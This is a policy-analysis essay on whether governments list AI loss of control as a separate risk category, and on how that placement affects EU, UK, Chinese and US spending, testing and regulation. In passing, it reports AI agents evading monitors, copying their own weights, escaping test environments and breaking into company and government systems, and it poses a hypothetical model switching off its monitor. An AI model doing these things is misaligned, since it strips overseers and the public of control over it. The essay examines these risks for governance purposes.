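On 23 September 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, warned of a "realistic possibility" that superintelligent machines will emerge within five years. NDTV's introduction applies the phrase to people losing control of such machines, but the passage it quotes applies it to their emergence. British intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" for a chance of roughly 40 to 50 per cent, though the institute may have meant it more loosely. The institute warns that human control "could disappear" if AI systems devise strategies that institutions cannot evaluate and act faster than organisations can respond. The probability of losing control is therefore lower than the probability that superintelligence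 emerges, unless control could also fail without it. The quoted passages do not estimate the difference.

Researchers' own estimates vary just as widely:

- Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).
- Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would be catastrophic, describes the median view in a survey of AI researchers as "something like a 10% chance". TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) carries both this second-hand figure and the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown.
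- Many computer scientists agree with LeCun that the warnings are inflated, according to Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*.

A survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Someone might hold that policy preference because they worry about job losses or bioweapons, without expecting a loss of control.

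Surveys and forecasts show that informed people take the risk seriously and disagree about its size. Nobody can check their accuracy, because there are no past cases to compare them with. They suit a scientific synthesis, which can include disagreement, and they help show that the risk is foreseeable. They could supply the number missing from a register, though the analysts would have to choose between 15 and 75 per cent. They do not meet NIST's standard, because a forecast is not an empirical record.

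### The evidence dilemma and its limits

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report describes the evidence dilemma facing governments. If they act early, they may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared or too late to prevent harm. The UN panel puts more weight on the risk of waiting, writing that policymakers need evidence to decide but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late".

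One objection is that this argument could justify listing any risk, since evidence is always thin for an event that has not happened and someone can always say that waiting is dangerous. Similar reasoning can also support weaker safeguards. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, calls for officials to accept them before the evidence is in, on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

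The reply is right that the dilemma alone cannot justify listing a risk. It only gives a reason not to treat missing evidence as proof of safety. The best candidate for a test that separates loss of control from an invented danger is whether researchers have observed some of the steps that would lead to the harm. They have seen models evade monitors, copy their own weights and break into other companies' systems. The self-awareness in China's clause does not pass this test.

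Waiting for more evidence does little harm when a problem builds slowly and people can reverse it, but it may remove the chance to act when the harm could arrive quickly and be permanent. That supports an early listing for irreversible loss of control more than for a coding agent's mistakes, which companies can study as they happen.

Requiring a company to assess a scenario burdens it much less than banning its model, so the requirement can rest on weaker evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5 per cent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a priority for national security. That is reasonable if "priority" means monitoring and preparation. A 5 per cent estimate would be a weak basis for drastic action, because nobody can reliably tell a 5 per cent risk from a 0.5 per cent one.

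The UN panel also calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", because governments and companies can gather evidence sooner. It recommends tests that run in changing environments, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring of systems after release. All of these cost money, and some require companies to give outsiders much deeper access. Governments that invest less in them will face the dilemma for longer.

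### Findings that would change each list

Each standard responds to different news.

| List | What would strengthen the case | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| China's framework | An unexpected jump in a model's abilities | Probably nothing, since nobody can prove that a future event is impossible |
| EU Code of Practice | A model that copies itself and keeps running where its provider cannot reach it | Clean results from tests that reliably expose a model holding back |
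| Safety Report and UN panel | An incident that people could reverse only at extreme cost | Outside teams repeatedly failing to reproduce the behaviour |
| State laws | An escaped agent that reaches a hospital, power grid or payment system | Realistic drills in which operators keep losses far below the thresholds |
| UK National Risk Register | An incident rate based on records from several companies | A rate too low for the lowest band |
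| NIST's profile | Little more than a decision to revise it, since NIST has helped define a control incident | Evidence that the behaviour disappears under ordinary commercial settings |

OpenAI has reported a preliminary finding that its models attack less often in its commercial setup. Evidence of this kind would weaken the case for a NIST entry.

No finding would remove the category from the EU's list unless the drafters also revised the Code.

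An incident rate would help with more of these lists than any other finding. To establish one, a company would have to publish how many agent runs it carried out, how many broke their limits, and how it looked for violations. Most of the raw figures are in company records, so collecting them need not wait for a worse incident.

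## Whether the placement changes what governments do

One argument for giving loss of control its own category is that officials work on what is on their lists. If so, we would expect governments to put more money, staff and testing into the risk after listing it separately, and less if they drop the listing or never had one. The European Union, the United Kingdom, China and the United States are each a partial test. The July 2026 breach makes all four cases harder to interpret, because governments might have acted after it whatever their lists contained.

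### What the EU bought

The best evidence that spending followed a listing comes from the EU. On 10 July 2025, the month the drafters finished the Code of Practice, the AI Office invited bids for outside help in assessing general-purpose AI. The deadline was 25 August, according to the EU AI Office's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025). The €9.08 million tender had six contracts. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*, they cover CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, sociotechnical risks, and software for testing agents. The first four are the risks that the Code makes it compulsory to assess.

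The EU AI Office wants the winning bidder for each of the five risk lots to run workshops that produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, and then to build tests that are "private to the Commission". The thresholds and tests would be especially useful for loss of control. Each provider sets its own risk tiers under the Code, so the Office's thresholds would give officials something to compare those tiers with. Private tests are harder for a company to train towards, or for a model to learn to recognise.

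The order of events supports the claim that the listing mattered. The first draft of the Code listed loss of control in November 2024, eight months before the tender, and the breach came a year after the tender. But the listing explains how the Office divided the money better than why it spent it. The AI Act gives the Office powers to monitor providers and evaluate their models, so it would have needed outside tests under almost any list. Sociotechnical risks also got their own lot in the tender without being on the compulsory list. The separate entry probably stopped officials from folding loss of control into the contract on cyber offence.

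It is unclear how far this work has got. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February that its consortium, led by the research group FAR.AI, had won the CBRN lot. The announcement does not show who, if anyone, is building the loss-of-control tests. An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, but the lots need not be equal.

The AI Office also has a unit for AI safety, one of several on the European Commission's organisation chart. In July 2026 the EU AI Office (2026) was recruiting people to help it demand documents, order corrective action and impose fines. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI began the following month, which is enough to explain the timing. The European Commission has also been consulting experts on how independent and well qualified the Code's outside evaluators must be. That work applies to all four compulsory risks.

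### How companies responded

It is hard to find a change in companies' safety frameworks that the EU listing clearly caused. In November 2025 Stix and colleagues found that some developers, including Google DeepMind, had voluntarily promised to assess abilities that could help a model "undermine human control". Others, such as OpenAI, discussed loss of control in their system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Company practice also had some influence on the drafters' list.

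The most specific change on record is OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing after severe alerts, which the company wrote after the breach and about a year after signing the Code.

Signing has not given companies a common standard either. In October 2026 a House of Commons committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the Code, but Meta had not. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee's evidence was that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. The Code permits this because each signatory sets its own tiers.

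### Britain's institute after its change of name

In February 2025, ministers gave the AI Security Institute its current name and used only examples of misuse to illustrate its new focus. Eleven months later, its control and alignment teams were still working and funding outside research, which suggests that the new label did not steer the institute away from research on control.

The published figures do not show whether that work grew. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, reports that the institute has roughly 100 staff and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, but neither figure separates control from other subjects. The work the institute demonstrated to the newspaper was on misuse. Its testers got a chatbot to provide a recipe for anthrax, and had recently needed about six hours to extract hacking tips from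 OpenAI's newest model.

The newspaper compares the British institute's total of £360 million with the roughly $10 million that the American centre would receive in 2026 alone, which makes the British institute look 48 times richer. The Associated Press compares annual budgets and puts the American one at about an eighth of the British one, which implies some $80 million a year for Britain. At that rate £360 million would last six years. The gap is still large, but it is a gap in spending on testing AI for every kind of risk.

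Political pressure over the institute's subject matter began about a year before it was renamed. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated but did not rule out catastrophe, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The renaming is more consistent with that criticism than with any new evidence about the risk.

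After the incidents of summer 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised on 12 October to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. The amendments would include the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, he also said that the digital department, the NCSC and the institute would work out how to contain incidents involving agents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, points out that the plans contain no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She adds that the reporting duty might apply only to victims, meaning the operators of essential services. In a case like the July breach, such a duty would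 have applied to the company in Hugging Face's position but not to the one in OpenAI's.

### China's standards

China's standards committee, TC260, turned its first framework into a work plan within four months. In January 2025 it published a draft "AI Safety Standards System", which Sheehan and Singer describe as a map of the current and future standards needed to implement the framework. By October 2025, some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after releasing the second version of the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

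The framework as a whole therefore leads to further work, but it is much less clear that the clause on uncontrollable AI does. TC260 finished the labelling standards first, and these serve the party's long-standing concern with online content. The grading standard could affect loss of control, because one of its criteria is a system's intelligence, but it covers every risk in the framework. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "a bit bureaucratic" and judge that China's evaluation of frontier risks lags behind America's. They give no budget or staff numbers for work on control.

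Events shaped the lists as well. Sheehan and Singer attribute much of what was new in the second version to the spread of open-source models and the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. The July breach may explain some of the material on agents in version 3.0, but not the release itself, since TC260 had also published versions in the two previous Septembers.

### American work without a category

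President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the federal category and the reporting duty together, so the effect of the list cannot be separated from the effect of the election in this case.

Federal work on control then continued under other headings. The ten practices for control incidents are the kind of output that a risk category is supposed to lead to. Before the breach, the AI Action Plan had already proposed research at DARPA, and NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents.

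The centre's funding is small. The New York Times reported it as $10 million in May, and the Associated Press gave the same figure on 30 November, after the breach and after the centre had changed its name. Governments rarely change a budget mid-year, so the unchanged figure is weak evidence about whether incidents drive spending.

One American contract does fit the claim that placement changes what governments do. SecureBio reports that the centre had earlier hired it to develop biological evaluations, and the centre's official priorities included biosecurity but not loss of control. A single contract cannot establish a pattern, especially since some of the centre's work may be secret.

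American policy also limited what Britain could do. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing American frontier models, and the British institute had resumed its tests by October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Including a risk on a British list would not have prevented the interruption.

### Whether incidents and politics explain both

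The rival explanation is that events change politicians' minds, and that this leads to both new lists and new spending. Events in Britain in autumn 2026 fit this explanation well. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that MPs summoned the four developers in September after warnings from industry leaders and whistleblowers, and planned to ask whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of deceptive behaviour and loss of human control. When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its longer inquiry, it cited whistleblower testimony, the resignations of safety experts and warnings from security officials in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

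Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also used the breach as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions, under a heading about risks spreading beyond human control, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

An earlier episode shows that mentioning a risk can achieve little on its own. MI5's warning in October 2025 led to a debate in the Lords (Hansard, 2026), but the more concrete promises came nine months later, after agents had broken into real systems.

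AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Andy Burnham when he became prime minister in July, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. The breach also happened in July, but it did not obviously change his mind. Tom Ough of the magazine UnHerd argues that it took the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute to do that.

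On present evidence the attack on the department was misuse, since Burnham said only that AI tools had enabled it. Yet his response was largely about keeping humans in control. That part of the message came from the letter by the institute, which had been studying the subject for years. In October 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) named loss of control among the risks for the Bletchley summit to discuss. An early listing like this may influence governments slowly, by helping to create a group of experts whose advice is ready when an incident makes ministers ask for it.

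The UK case is weak evidence that the list changed policy. Rishi Sunak's government wrote the list and created the institute within days of each other, so the list may only have recorded a concern ministers already had. The EU case is stronger evidence because independent chairs drafted the list and the AI Office placed the orders. But the Office also organised the drafting and commented on the results, and it may have favoured work on loss of control from the start.

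Incidents seem to explain the timing of most government action in 2026. They do not explain the European tender, which is the only purchase among the four cases that names loss of control, or the British research, which continued through a year and a half when the political mood was against it.

### What MPs say a category needs

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The committee starts from recent incidents in which agents broke out of test environments and gained access to government systems. The first gap is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds", and most of the others are missing powers, such as the power to test a model, verify a company's claims, require incident reports or halt a release. The lack of an official category for loss of control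 is not one of the ten.

A hypothetical case shows why definitions come first. Suppose the AI Security Institute finds that a model switches off its monitor in 3 of 1,000 test runs. The developer considers this acceptable because another alarm went off each time, but the institute disagrees. If the law merely listed loss of control as a risk, both sides could cite it. If ministers had set a limit of 1 run in 1,000, the model would exceed it.

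The limit would still achieve nothing unless the institute had the power to test the model and somebody had the power to stop its release. At present the institute tests models by agreement. The committee stresses that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access before release or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's.

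Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept and answer to Parliament for the decision, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing as well as releases. This matters for an event like the July breach, which happened before any release. Keeping the institute separate from the regulator presumably also protects its relations with companies, which might share less with a body that could punish them.

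There are good objections to setting thresholds first. There is no agreed threshold for loss of control, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 means little until officials specify which tests it applies to. A developer could also train its model to pass those tests without making it safer in other situations. The European tender suggests that officials could instead list the risk, then pay experts to propose thresholds, and only then enforce them. Britain could do something similar with the international standards that, according to the Prime Minister's Office, the institute will publish for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

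The committee is still right to put defining limits before enforcing them, since a regulator can hardly punish a company for breaking a limit that nobody has set. Jurisdiction is the harder problem. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside the reach of British law. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market but could not stop a test in California. The government may also reject the report's proposals, which are only recommendations.

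### Who owns the risk, and what they tend to miss

A placement also affects which officials answer for the risk. The table lists the usual owner under each placement. The last column is an inference from each owner's job and powers, not a record of failures.

| Placement | Usual owner | What the owner tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Own category, EU | AI Office | Escapes during development; the hours in which someone has to stop a runaway system |
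| Own category, US states | Emergency agencies, and a financial regulator's office in New York | Escapes that injure nobody |
| Malfunction | Regulators of particular sectors | Models that no sector uses yet |
| Security | Intelligence and cyber agencies | Overseers who gradually stop checking |
| Future risk | A standards committee or a foresight team | The point at which the risk becomes a present one |
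| Nowhere | Whoever responds to the damage | Prevention |

The malfunction row is partly hypothetical, because no government in this comparison assigns the work by the International AI Safety Report's headings. Britain comes closest in its guidance to ordinary regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the result, in which many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. A medical regulator can act on a faulty diagnostic tool, but no regulator is obviously responsible for an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

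Because Britain treats the risk as a security matter, several bodies share responsibility for it. Security minister Dan Jarvis leads the programme on cyberattacks, MI5 will house the new assessment centre, and the digital department shares the planning for agent incidents with the NCSC and the institute. A Cabinet committee under the prime minister oversees them. If the House of Commons committee is right about the missing powers, none of them can order a developer to shut down a model. The human rights committee also found that the government's important steps to reduce risk were concentrated on national security, so its complaint concerns discrimination and privacy more than agents. People who lose a benefit because staff stopped questioning a program's decisions could be left out of both the security work and the committee's complaint.

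Whichever office is responsible for the risk, other people make many of the decisions that determine it. Stix and colleagues recommend managing three things that an organisation can control without understanding a model's inner tendencies: the setting in which it uses the system, the resources the system can reach, and the permissions it has. Hospital IT managers and ministry purchasing teams make these choices every week, usually without consulting an AI regulator or security agency.

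The British government is one of these users. ITPro reports that two pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, and Narayan wants to extend the work urgently. This is a reasonable defence against hackers, but an agent that searches a government network for flaws may need the kind of access that would make an escape serious. Some of the ministers promoting the searches are also responsible for containing escapes.
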